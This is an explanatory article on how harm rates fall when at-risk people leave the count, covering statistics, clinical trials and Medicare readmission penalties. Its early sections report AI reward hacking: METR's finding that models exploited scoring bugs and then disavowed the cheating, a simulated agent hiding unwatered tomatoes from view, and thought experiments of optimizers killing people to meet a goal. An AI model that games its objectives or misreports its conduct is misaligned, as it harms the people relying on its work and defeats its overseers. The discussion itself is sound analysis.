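# Harm rates that can be lowered by removing the people at risk

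## What a harm rate is and how removing people lowers it

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by a number of people, cases or units of time, such as deaths per thousand operations, injuries per million hours worked, or new cancers per 100,000 people per year. Governments, hospitals and technology companies use these rates to judge whether people are getting safer, and they often reward whoever lowers one. A harm rate can fall because fewer people are harmed, or because the people most likely to be harmed are no longer in the calculation.

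The simplest case is a system told to minimise the rate of cancer. Such a system might look for better treatments, but it might also lower the rate without curing anyone, by killing people. If it killed everyone, nobody would have cancer, and on most measures the result would be perfect. Killing only the current patients would immediately bring the share of living people with cancer to zero, and killing old people and heavy smokers would reduce the number of new cases for years.

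### Where the example comes from

The best-known version is in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which is about AI far more intelligent than people. Alexander imagines a system whose only goal is to cure cancer, and which judges a plan by how much cancer it leaves, how fast it works and how likely it is to succeed. Breaking into a nuclear base and launching the missiles at everyone does well on all three measures, whereas medicines take years to develop and might work only some of the time.

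The argument goes back to 1958, when the philosopher R. N. Smart published a short reply to negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to reduce suffering. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so on this view the ruler ought to use it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites Smart and applies the point to machines. It says that a powerful system built to minimise human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill all humans, since "no humans, no human suffering". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Muehlhauser and Helm both worked, has the same line in a text that dates from 2013. The researcher Stuart Armstrong told The Next Web (2014) about an email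 virus filter that becomes superintelligent and works out that killing everybody and shutting down every computer would solve its problem. None of these stories involves malice. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the fear as being of a system that damages people's core interests "in blind pursuit" of a goal somebody gave it.

Alexander's story often gets mixed up with another cancer story, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Thorstad (2026) quotes at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Russell imagines a system that looks for a cure as fast as possible and therefore gives every living person tumours to test drugs on them. The number of cancers goes up, and everybody stays in the count. Russell's objective lacks a penalty for what happens while the system looks for a cure. The problem with harm rates is the one in Alexander's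 story, where the score itself improves when people die.

### Proxies and optimizers

An optimizer is anything that searches for actions that score well on a stated objective. It may be a trained AI system, a search algorithm, or an institution under incentives, such as a hospital that gets a bonus for low mortality. Its objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers care about. In machine learning, for example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automated tests stands in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is scoring well on the proxy by a strategy the designers did not want. In one of the early cases Rogero recounts, a program steering a boat in a racing game kept circling to collect bonus items and never finished the race.

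Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, remarks that an objective can be "almost" right and still have a disastrous optimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with a small model whose score rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Only some combinations of the two are achievable, and the highest-scoring of these has plenty of meals and no satisfaction. A harm rate can have the same problem, because both protecting people and removing them lower it, and an optimizer will favour whichever is easier given the actions available to it.

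Thorstad doubts that capable systems would make mistakes of this kind, because language models have a good grasp of what people mean and do not receive their goals as a bare formula. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is fair evidence about understanding. Alexander had answered ten years earlier that understanding and motive are separate, so a system may know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue what they wrote. Software tasks have since supplied some evidence for this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, and that disavowed such cheating when asked about it.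 Rogero reprints a METR table showing the share of attempts that involved reward hacking. It was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Cheating on a programming task is very different from killing patients, and these results don't predict that a system would do so. But they do show that "it will do what we want" doesn't follow from "it understands what we want". Nor does it follow when the optimizer is a hospital board, which has understood all along what patients want.

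### The arithmetic

A harm rate is a count of harms (the numerator) divided by a number of people or cases, or an amount of time (the denominator). Both depend on the risk set, which is the people who, at a given moment, are still present, observed and able to suffer the harm. Someone who leaves the risk set can add no more harms to the numerator but may still count in the denominator, depending on how the rate is defined.

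Suppose a group of 1,000 people includes 100 who are frail and 900 who are robust. Each year, frail people suffer an average of 2 harms each, such as bad falls, and robust people suffer 0.1. The frail people therefore suffer 200 harms and the robust people 90, for a total of 290, or 0.29 per person. If the 100 frail people are removed on the first day of the year, the remaining 900 suffer 90 harms, or 0.10 per person. The rate has dropped by almost two thirds, even though nobody is safer and the robust people are harmed as often as before.

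Removing half of each group regardless of risk, 50 frail people and 450 robust ones, leaves 500 people who suffer 145 harms. That is half the original number of harms, but the rate per remaining person is still 0.29.

Those rates use the people still present as the denominator. The denominator could instead be all 1,000 original members, including those no longer present, or the time lived, measured in person-years. Someone who is alive and present all year contributes one person-year, and someone who dies at the end of June contributes half. The table gives all three rates and adds a treatment that halves the harms of the frail while everyone stays in the group. The rate "per person still present" counts only harms to people who are there at the end of the year.

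| What happens | Harms in the year | Per original member | Per person still present | Per person-year lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 290 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| All the frail removed at the start | 90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half of each group removed at the start | 145 | 0.145 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| All the frail removed at mid-year | 190 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Treatment halves the harms of the frail | 190 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

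Selective removal, which targets the people at highest risk, lowers all three rates. Uniform removal lowers only the rate per original member, because the removed people's harms disappear from the numerator while the people themselves stay in the denominator, counted as unharmed.

In the last two rows, halving the suffering of 100 frail people through treatment and removing those same people in the middle of the year both result in 190 harms, or 0.19 per original member. Nobody could tell from that rate which had happened. Among the people still present, the rate is much lower with removal (0.10) than with treatment (0.19). Per year lived, the rate is slightly lower with treatment, but only because the removal came late. Removing the same people in January would have given a rate of 0.10, well below the rate with treatment.

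A short formula covers the general case. Suppose N people are present, with an average of R harms each, and somebody removes one person whose own expected number of harms is r. The new average is (N × R − r) / (N − 1), which differs from the old one by (R − r) / (N − 1). So the rate per person present falls exactly when r is greater than R, that is, when the removed person was at above-average risk. In the example, taking out a robust person pushes the rate up a little. (The same arithmetic rewards padding: admit another 1,000 robust people and the rate becomes 390 / 2,000, or 0.195, with no frail person better off.)

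Once the frail are gone, everybody left has the average risk of 0.10, so further removals don't lower the average. In real populations, no two people have quite the same risk, so somebody is always above the current average, and an optimizer with no other concerns could keep removing people until only the safest was left. The rate per person present can therefore fall no lower than that person's risk. Each removal, even of a robust person, lowers the rate per original member by the removed person's remaining expected harms divided by 1,000, so that rate reaches zero when nobody is left, unless the removal itself counts as a harm.

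If a harm rate is divided by the number of people still present, removing everyone makes it 0/0. The same happens if it is divided by time lived and everyone is removed at the start. Because 0/0 is undefined, someone has to assign a score to an empty group. Scoring it zero makes extinction the best possible outcome, while giving it the worst score rules extinction out. This choice may be a single line of code, written to stop a program from crashing, and the same line causes trouble in the milder setting of programs that return empty output. An optimizer can also avoid 0/0 by leaving one healthy person alive. If the measure is the share of living people who have cancer, that world scores 0/1, which is zero whatever score an empty group gets.

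### Ways of taking people out of the count

Most removal in ordinary life happens by means other than killing, which thought experiments dwell on because it is vivid. An insurer can refuse an applicant with heart disease, whose later heart attack then never appears in the insurer's figures. A clinic can use long queues or indifferent care to drive away patients, especially the frail, who then come to harm elsewhere. A government can prevent people from existing, for instance by discouraging births in families that carry an inherited disease. Anyone who keeps the statistics can stop observing people, by closing the clinic that diagnoses them or ending follow-up after thirty days.

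How easily an auditor can detect a removal depends largely on when it happens. People who are killed or driven away had already joined the group, so their names are on the original list and an auditor can ask what became of them. People who are refused entry never joined, so a list of those admitted will look complete, and only a list of applicants would reveal the gap. Nobody could have listed the people who never come into existence.

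Ending observation is unusual because the harm continues. If the people in charge of the example group no longer observe the 100 frail members but leave them in the denominator, they will record 90 harms among 1,000 people, a rate of 0.09, in a year when 290 harms occurred. Thorstad mentions a small example from a 2017 experiment, in which a simulated agent was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

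A rule against killing is a poor fix, partly because even a perfectly worded one would still let a system lower the harm rate by refusing people, driving them away, preventing births or ending observation. A less serious weakness, raised by Alexander, is that such a rule is hard to word. If the ban is too narrow, a system might get around it by releasing a virus that kills people. But a ban on causing any death would forbid a real cure for cancer, because someone among a million people saved will go on to commit a murder. This objection may be too clever, since courts manage to apply laws against homicide.

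A harm rate can also fall by more than one route at once. *AI risk*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that is tasked with raising human happiness as measured by surveys and publicly executes anyone who reports being unhappy. The executions take low scorers out of the average, which is selective removal. Because they are public, they also teach the survivors to report being happy, so unhappiness no longer shows up in the survey even among the people still in it.

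### Where removal ends and prevention begins

Removal means taking people out of a harm statistic without protecting them. An act that does protect them isn't removal, even if it is monstrous. *AI risk* gives another example, a spam filter with enormous power that could have all the spammers killed, shut down the internet, or have everyone killed. Killing the spammers is abominable, but it counts as prevention of spam because it protects the recipients. Shutting down the internet also protects them, though it does ruinous damage. Only killing everyone ends spam by removing the people who would have received it.

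People can also leave the risk set without being removed. When an owner closes a dangerous mine, every miner leaves the risk set for mining accidents, just as they would if they had all died. The accident rate per working miner is 0/0 in both cases. After the closure the miners are alive and uninjured, but someone has to check on them to know that, because the rate contains no information about them.

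Two other ways of improving a score belong elsewhere, because the people stay in the count. One is to treat a marker instead of the disease, as when a drug corrects a blood reading but does nothing for the illness the reading was meant to track. MIRI's FAQ describes an extreme form in which harm is defined as pain, so a superintelligence could improve the score by rewiring people to feel none. Everyone is still under observation, but the measure no longer tracks harm. The other is falsifying records, where a person under observation is harmed and somebody records that they were not. Ending observation is similar to falsification, but each entry in the file may be true, and any deception lies in what the file leaves out. An auditor can check a false entry against the patient, but has to notice that a patient is missing before investigating the omission.

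Lowering a harm rate by taking people out of the count is prevention rather than removal if those people are better off than they would have been had they stayed in. The 100 frail people are not better off for being dead or turned away. The miners probably are better off, though a miner who finds no other work might disagree, and that would be a relevant objection. The criterion depends on a view about death. Someone who believed, like the ruler in Smart's story, that a painless death is better than a life with any suffering would count the dead as better off, and choosing the denominator more carefully would not settle that dispute.

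Preventive surgery can protect a patient by removing almost all her capacity to suffer a harm. When a woman with a high inherited risk of breast cancer has both breasts removed, her chance of the disease drops close to zero. Her death would have much the same effect on the cancer rate, but after surgery she is alive and can say whether the exchange was worth it. Suppose that for most women the operation, with its pain, risks and permanence, is about as bad as a 20% chance of cancer. A woman whose risk is 60% gains by having it, while a woman whose risk is 10% loses, even though her operation also lowers the cancer rate. An optimizer scored on breast cancer alone would operate on both, which would protect the first woman but leave the second worse off for the sake of a better score.

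The effect of barring minors from a risky product is harder to judge, because the company can no longer observe them. Suppose the 100 frail people are the under-age users of a gambling app and the 900 robust ones are its adult users. A ban lowers the app's harm rate from 0.29 to 0.10 per user, whatever the minors do next. If they give up gambling, each is spared 2 harms a year, and the ban has prevented harm. If they move to an unlicensed site where each suffers 3 harms a year, total harm rises from 290 to 390, and the company has only driven them away. The company's figures are the same in both cases, because it no longer has records on the minors, the only people whose outcomes differ.

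## Death as a competing event

Death is a competing event, meaning an event after which the harm of interest can no longer occur. A man who dies of a heart attack in March cannot die of prostate cancer in June. By contrast, a minor who leaves the gambling app may still lose money elsewhere, and a patient enough auditor could find out.

This makes death different from ordinary missing data. Suppose two patients leave a five-year cancer study after two years, a woman because she moves abroad and a man because he dies. The woman may or may not get cancer over the next three years, and the researchers don't know which. This is censoring, which means that observation of a person ends before anyone knows whether the harm occurred. The man certainly won't get cancer in those three years, so the researchers can correctly enter a zero for him. But they would enter the same zero for a patient whom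 the doctors had protected from cancer.

Whether death counts as censoring depends on the question. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a censoring event as one that leaves a person's later outcomes unknown. If the researchers want to know how many people will actually get cancer, the man's death isn't a censoring event, because it leaves nothing unknown. If they want to know how many would get cancer in a world where nobody died of anything else, they don't know whether he would have got it, so his death is a censoring event, like the woman's move abroad.

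### Who stays in the count

A hazard is the rate of an event at a given moment among those who can still have it. To estimate the cause-specific hazard of a harm, researchers take everyone who is alive and unharmed at that moment, called the risk set, and count how many suffer the harm in the next short interval. They then divide that count by the number of people in the risk set and by the length of the interval. People leave the risk set when they suffer the harm, when they die, or when the researchers lose track of them.

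Cumulative incidence is the share of the original group that has suffered the harm by a given time. Its denominator includes people who have since died. It resembles the rate per original member in the example of the 1,000 people, except that each person counts at most once.

The hazard of a harm and its cumulative incidence can move in opposite directions. A drug might raise the hazard and still leave fewer people harmed, because it kills many people before the harm can occur. Fine and Gray (1999), in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk*, wanted a regression model that described cumulative incidence directly, since clinicians had begun to use it and found it easier to explain. They modeled the subdistribution hazard, which is the rate of the harm among everyone who has not yet suffered it, including people who have died. Someone who dies in the first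 year without suffering the harm stays in the denominator in every later year.

According to *Wild Bootstrap for Counting Process-Based Statistics* (2023), Fine and Gray acknowledged in their original paper that "risk set" is a misleading name for a group containing people who can't have the event. The construction still works mathematically. If F(t) is the cumulative incidence at time t and λ(t) is the subdistribution hazard, then F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫λ), with the integral running from 0 to t, so λ is enough to calculate the share harmed without a separate model of deaths.

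Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, show that the subdistribution hazard equals the cause-specific hazard multiplied by a "reduction factor", the proportion of Fine and Gray's group that is still alive. The factor starts at 1 and falls as people die. A higher death rate therefore lowers the subdistribution hazard even when the living are in as much danger as before.

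### Raising the death rate

Suppose everyone in a group has the same constant harm hazard, a, and the same constant death hazard, d, both per year. After s years, the share still alive and unharmed is exp(−(a + d)s), because both events deplete the group. During the next short stretch of time, ds, the share who suffer the harm is a × exp(−(a + d)s) ds. Adding up these slices from the start to time t gives the cumulative incidence:

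a/(a + d) × (1 − exp(−(a + d)t))

The second factor is the share of the group that has either suffered the harm or died by time t, and the fraction in front is the harm's portion of those events. Replacing a with d in the numerator gives the share who die before suffering the harm.

If a group has a harm hazard of 0.1 a year and a death hazard of 0.05, about 35% suffer the harm within five years and 18% die first. If the death hazard rises to 0.5, only 16% suffer the harm and 79% die first. The share harmed falls by more than half, although the harm hazard is unchanged for those still alive.

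| Measure | Death hazard 0.05 | Death hazard 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard of the harm | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cumulative incidence over five years | 35% | 16% |
| Share who die first | 18% | 79% |
| Subdistribution hazard at year five | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| Five-year risk, treating deaths as censoring | 39% | 39% |

These deaths will mislead anyone who reads cumulative incidence or the subdistribution hazard as a measure of safety. By the fifth year, 73% of the people in the denominator of Fine and Gray's subdistribution hazard are alive in the first scenario and 6% in the second, although the cause-specific hazard is the same in both.

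The last row comes from the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way of drawing survival curves, with each person who dies treated as if they had left the study. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* warns that this overestimates the true probability of the event. As a forecast, 39% is far too high for a group in which most people die first, because it is the share who would suffer the harm if nobody died. But it doesn't change when the death rate rises, so it is a better guide to whether the living have become safer.

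None of this makes cumulative incidence a bad statistic. A health service that needs to know how many hip fractures to prepare for should use the figure that takes deaths into account. The mistake is to treat a fall in it as protection, or to pay somebody for the fall. (A hospital judged on readmissions is in this position, since patients who die after discharge don't come back.)

Paul Allison, who teaches statistics seminars, demonstrated the error with simulated data in Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks*. He generated 10,000 cases with two competing events, A and B, and a variable Z that affected only B. The cause-specific analysis correctly found almost no effect of Z on A. The Fine and Gray analysis found that each standard deviation of Z lowered the rate of A by about 19%, because Z brought on B sooner and left fewer cases to experience A. Allison notes that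 Fine and Gray never offered their model as a way to isolate causes.

### When the frail die first

The cause-specific hazard stayed at 0.10 in the table only because everyone had the same risk. If instead half the group is frail, with a harm hazard of 0.18, and half is robust, with a harm hazard of 0.02, the average still starts at 0.10. With a death hazard of 0.05 for everyone, the average among those still alive and unharmed falls to 0.070 after five years, because harm removes frail people from the risk set faster than robust people. If the death hazard is 0.5 for the frail and still 0.05 for the robust, the average harm hazard falls to 0.027 over the same period, although each person's own harm hazard stays constant.

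The cause-specific hazard falls if a treatment kills the frail, though not if it kills people at random. This can happen even in a randomised trial. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on the first day, but if the treatment affects who survives, the survivors in the two groups gradually become less alike. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes this as a loss of randomisation over time. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* explains that it can happen even when death is the only event under study, because the most susceptible people die off sooner in one group than in the other.

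Allison recommends the cause-specific hazard for causal questions, while Young and colleagues advise against routinely using any hazard to measure a treatment's effect, because survivors differ. Allison's second simulation partly supports Young and colleagues. It added a hidden risk factor that made both events more likely. This made the censoring informative, meaning that whether a person left through one event was now related to their risk of the other. Z still had no effect on A, but the cause-specific analysis estimated that Z lowered A's rate by about 6%. The Fine and Gray analysis was further off, at 17%. Researchers can adjust for measured risk factors, but no test can establish from the data alone that censoring is uninformative.

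### Total and direct effects

Young and colleagues prefer to compare risks, meaning the share of people who suffer the harm by a fixed date, and they show two ways to do so. The total effect of a treatment is the share who would suffer the harm if everyone received the treatment minus the share who would suffer it if nobody did, with deaths occurring as they may. This includes harm avoided because people died first. The direct effect is the same difference in an imagined world where nobody in either group dies from other causes.

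Suppose a treatment causes the increase in the death hazard from 0.05 to 0.5 in the example with equal risks. Its total effect on the harm is a reduction of 19 percentage points, and its direct effect is zero.

By working through their own definitions, the statisticians Young and colleagues arrive at the thought experiment of curing cancer by killing everyone. Suppose that estrogen, given to men with prostate cancer, immediately killed all of them through cardiovascular disease, and that men on placebo died only of prostate cancer. No man on estrogen would die of prostate cancer, so the total effect of estrogen on prostate cancer death would be protective, and saying so would not be a statistical error.

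An optimizer told to make the total effect as favourable as possible would therefore have a reason to kill people as early as possible. Using the direct effect removes that reason, because it is calculated as if deaths from other causes didn't happen, so causing them doesn't improve it. But it doesn't give the optimizer any reason to keep people alive. Suppose a drug lowers the harm hazard from 0.10 to 0.09 per year and kills half its users in the first week. With other deaths eliminated, the five-year risk of harm is 36% on the drug and 39% without it, so the direct effect favours the drug.

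The direct effect is also impossible to observe, because it requires a world without other causes of death. Young and colleagues point out that no real study could create such a world. Researchers have to use survivors with similar records to estimate what would have happened to the people who died. An optimizer scored on this estimate could improve its score by killing people who were at higher risk than their records suggested, since their outcomes would then be estimated from healthier people with matching records. If it killed everybody, there would be no survivors to estimate from.

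Young and colleagues suggest reporting a treatment's total effect on the harm alongside its total effect on the competing event. In the estrogen example, a doctor would see that prostate cancer deaths went down and cardiovascular deaths went up. An optimizer, however, needs a single score, so somebody has to choose how to weight the two effects. The simplest choice is to add them, counting every death equally, but the sum measures overall survival and no longer shows the treatment's effect on the cancer.

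### Diethylstilbestrol and prostate cancer

The estrogen example is an exaggerated version of a real trial. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic estrogen that doctors gave to men with prostate cancer. The Veterans Administration Cooperative Urological Research Group ran three large randomised trials of hormone treatments between 1960 and 1975. In the first, men taking 5 mg of DES a day had a much higher risk of cardiovascular disease than men taking placebo. Bailar and Byar (1970) report in *Estrogen treatment for cancer of the prostate* that the group then began a second trial comparing placebo with doses of 0.2 mg, 1 mg and 5 mg.

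Young and colleagues reanalysed data from a four-group trial of 502 patients, comparing 125 men who received high-dose estrogen with 127 who received placebo. Prostate cancer killed 26 men on estrogen and 35 on placebo, while other causes killed 63 and 54. The estrogen group therefore had nine fewer deaths from prostate cancer and nine more from other causes, and each group had 89 deaths in total.

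The estimated five-year risk of dying of prostate cancer was 0.76 to 0.78 times as high on estrogen as on placebo, depending on the method. This ratio measures the total effect. The risk of dying of something else was 1.19 to 1.28 times as high. The ratio for the direct effect on prostate cancer death was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to no effect. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that more than half of the apparent protection disappears when the other deaths are hypothetically eliminated.

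That reading needs a lot of caution because the 95% confidence interval for each of these ratios includes 1, and the interval for the direct effect runs from below 0.6 to about 1.5. The researchers also had only measurements from the start of the trial, such as age and history of heart disease, to guess how the men who died of other causes would have fared.

The lower dose offers better evidence. *Hormone therapy for prostate cancer*, the research group's summary of its three trials, concludes that 1 mg and 5 mg had an equivalent effect on the cancer, and that 1 mg carried less cardiovascular hazard. If DES had reduced cancer deaths only by killing men first, the 1 mg dose, which killed fewer of them, should have looked less effective against the cancer. Because it didn't, DES probably did act on the tumour, and the cardiovascular deaths were a separate side effect that a smaller dose could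 reduce. At the higher dose, some men also died of cardiovascular causes before the cancer could kill them, but the trial is too small to determine how many of the nine "missing" cancer deaths this explains.

### Oxygen for premature babies

Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease that can blind babies born very early. Trials in the 1950s showed that unrestricted oxygen made it more common, and in the following decade doctors limited the oxygen they gave. But very premature babies need oxygen to survive. *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Carlo, Finer and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that the restriction caused 16 extra deaths for each case of blindness it prevented.

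They take the figure from Bolton and Cross's *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1974), which uses an older name for the disease. Bolton and Cross had no trial to go on, so they looked at death rates in the first days of life, which had been falling until the decline faltered from about 1951. In New York this happened only among babies of low birth weight, and it was more pronounced in the city than in the rest of the state. They inferred more than 20,000 unnecessary deaths in England and Wales since 1950, and more than 150,000 in the United States.

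Many things can affect a national death rate, so this is weak evidence for a number as exact as 16. The early trials were less alarming, but they were small. A meta-analysis cited in *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* pooled five of them and found less retinopathy without an increase in mortality. But Carlo and colleagues reported a combined rise in hospital deaths of 4.9 percentage points in the trials of the 1950s.

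Even if the estimate of 16 deaths for each case of blindness prevented is right, removal can account for only a small part of those deaths. Each death can prevent at most one future case of blindness, so at least 15 of every 16 babies died without reducing the number of blind children. Their deaths were a side effect of the policy, and a count of blind children would not have revealed them.

Carlo and colleagues reported on SUPPORT, a trial that could measure both death and retinopathy. It enrolled 1,316 babies born between 24 and just under 28 weeks of pregnancy, and randomly assigned them to a lower target for oxygen saturation (85 to 89%) or a higher one (91 to 95%). To keep staff from knowing which target a baby had been assigned, the researchers altered the monitors so that a reading of 90% meant 87% in the lower-target group and 93% in the higher-target group. Eye examinations began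 by 33 weeks, counted from the start of the pregnancy, so a baby born at 25 weeks could go up to two months without being examined for retinopathy, and might die in that time.

| Outcome | Lower oxygen | Higher oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Died before discharge | 130 of 654 (19.9%) | 107 of 662 (16.2%) |
| Severe retinopathy among survivors examined | 41 of 475 (8.6%) | 91 of 509 (17.9%) |
| Either of the two | 28.3% | 32.1% |

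With the lower target, severe retinopathy was about half as common among survivors, and deaths were about a quarter more common. The combined outcome, which the trial was designed to test, did not differ significantly between the groups.

The retinopathy figure alone can't settle whether less oxygen protected eyes. Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026), in *Robust Evaluation of Treatment Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Truncation by Death*, warn that comparing survivors can suggest an effect on an outcome when the treatment has affected only survival. The SUPPORT numbers limit how much of the difference deaths could explain. The groups were almost the same size, and the lower target led to 23 more deaths and 50 fewer known cases of severe retinopathy. Suppose that lower oxygen saved no baby who would otherwise have died, and that all 23 extra deaths were of babies who would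 otherwise have survived with severe retinopathy. The deaths would then explain 23 of the 50 missing cases. If those babies had only the 18% risk seen among survivors in the higher group, the deaths would explain about four. The babies were probably frailer than average, so the true number may well lie in between. Most of the reduction was therefore real protection, and most or all of the extra deaths were a separate harm from the same treatment.

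The later trials complicate this. SUPPORT was one of five trials with similar designs, which together enrolled 4,965 babies, according to *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn*. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* reports that, in the pooled results, the lower target raised the risk of death by 17% (confidence interval 4% to 31%). The effect on eyes was less consistent. *Retinopathy of prematurity* shows almost no difference in severe retinopathy in the Canadian trial (12.8% with lower oxygen, 13.1% with higher). In BOOST II, a group of trials in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, severe retinopathy fell from 13.5% to 10.6% with the lower target, while mortality rose from 15.9% to 23.1%. The rise in deaths there is more than twice the fall in retinopathy, so deaths among babies who would otherwise have developed severe retinopathy could in principle account for the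 whole improvement.

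## Hospitals and surgeons judged on a harm rate

American hospitals can lose money over a harm rate, whereas the doctors in the oxygen trials were not paid for a low rate of retinopathy. Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, Medicare has since October 2012 cut its payments to hospitals whose patients too often come back soon after leaving. Medicare is the public health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. A patient who dies at home a week after leaving hospital can't be readmitted, so on paper the death helps the hospital's score.

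### The measure and the penalty

The program counts unplanned returns to hospital, for any cause, within 30 days of discharge. It began with heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added chronic lung disease, coronary bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement. A return to almost any hospital counts against the hospital that discharged the patient, so a hospital gains nothing by steering former patients to a competitor.

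Medicare adjusts for risk because some hospitals treat sicker people than others. *Measuring performance for end-of-life care* (Haneuse, Schrag and colleagues, 2021) sets out the calculation. A statistical model predicts each patient's chance of being readmitted from recorded characteristics such as age and other illnesses. Medicare averages these chances over a hospital's patients twice, once with the hospital's own performance built into the model and once as if the same patients had gone to a typical hospital. The excess readmission ratio is the first average divided by the second, and a hospital with a ratio above 1 loses money.

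Medicare's penalty for an excess readmission can be many times the cost of the original stay. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the formula in *Online appendixes* (2018). The penalty is the payment for the original stay, multiplied by the number of excess readmissions and divided by the national readmission rate. About one heart failure patient in five is readmitted, so dividing by that rate multiplies the penalty by about five. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) puts the penalty for one excess heart failure readmission at almost five times the cost of the first admission. For hip and knee replacement, where few patients are readmitted, it is more than twenty times. A cap limits a hospital's total penalty to 3% of its basic Medicare payments. In fiscal year 2018 Medicare penalised 81% of hospitals, by an average of $217,000.

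The readmission rate covers only patients who leave the hospital alive, so a patient who dies during the first stay is never counted. But a patient who dies at home eight days after discharge stays in the denominator as someone who wasn't readmitted. The rate is therefore a cumulative incidence, and like any other, it falls when more patients die before they can be readmitted.

Medicare rewards hospitals for low death rates through a separate program with much less money. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, describes an analysis of 1,963 hospitals by Ahmad Abdul-Aziz, Scott Hummel and colleagues. Under the policy in force when the analysis appeared, a hospital could lose up to 3% of the relevant payments for readmissions and earn back only about 0.2% for low mortality. Hummel said the incentive to prevent an early death was a tenth of the incentive to prevent a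 readmission. In the 2014 data, about 17% of the hospitals lost money over readmissions even though more of their patients survived than expected, and another 16% did well on readmissions even though more of their patients died than expected.

### More deaths after heart failure

Heart failure is a chronic condition that sends many patients back to hospital repeatedly. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) studied 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals between 2006 and 2014. From the years before the program to the years with penalties, the risk-adjusted share readmitted within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, but the share who died within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

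A later and much larger study, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018), looked at 8.3 million hospital stays. It split the decade from April 2005 into four 30-month periods, two before Congress passed the law and two after, and measured deaths within 30 days of discharge. The table gives the change from each period to the next, in percentage points.

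| Condition | Before the program | After the law passed (2010) | After penalties began (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | no significant change |

Wadhera and colleagues took the first column as the existing trend and found that deaths after heart failure and pneumonia had risen significantly faster than before. Most of the increase was among patients who died without returning to hospital. One would expect this if hospitals were refusing beds to people who needed them, but also if more people were choosing to die at home.

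### A trend older than the program

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, used Medicare records for 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence of harm. They agreed that more heart failure patients were dying after discharge, but found that the rise had started as early as 2007 and that its slope didn't change significantly when the law passed or when the penalties began.

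Wadhera's heart failure figures fit this account well. Suppose mortality was flat until the second period began in October 2007, and then rose by 0.018 points a month, with no change of pace in 2010 or 2012. The average for the second period would be 0.27 points above the first, and each later period would be 0.54 points above the one before. The first increase would be smaller because mortality was flat throughout the first period. The observed increases were 0.27, 0.49 and 0.52 points. So the apparent acceleration in 2010 could come entirely from something that happened in 2007.

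The same approach doesn't work for pneumonia, where a first step of 0.04 would predict later steps of 0.08. The studies disagree about pneumonia. Khera and colleagues saw no significant change of slope for it either, and *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that pneumonia deaths at penalised hospitals were close to what earlier trends predicted, for both Black and white patients.

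Khera and colleagues found no significant change in the trend in heart failure deaths after the law passed, but their data can't rule out the excess of about 0.22 points that Wadhera and colleagues reported. In Khera's data, the estimated monthly rise in deaths went from 0.004 to 0.010 points, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.002 to 0.015. At the top of that interval, mortality over the next 30 months would have averaged about 0.22 points above the old trend.

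A shift in where people died also makes the rise in deaths after discharge harder to interpret. In Khera's unadjusted figures, heart failure deaths during the hospital stay fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. Combined mortality rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, a smaller increase than in the post-discharge figures alone. MedPAC points to the growing use of hospice care, which moves deaths out of the hospital. Wadhera and colleagues themselves found no significant increase when they counted all deaths within 45 days of admission.

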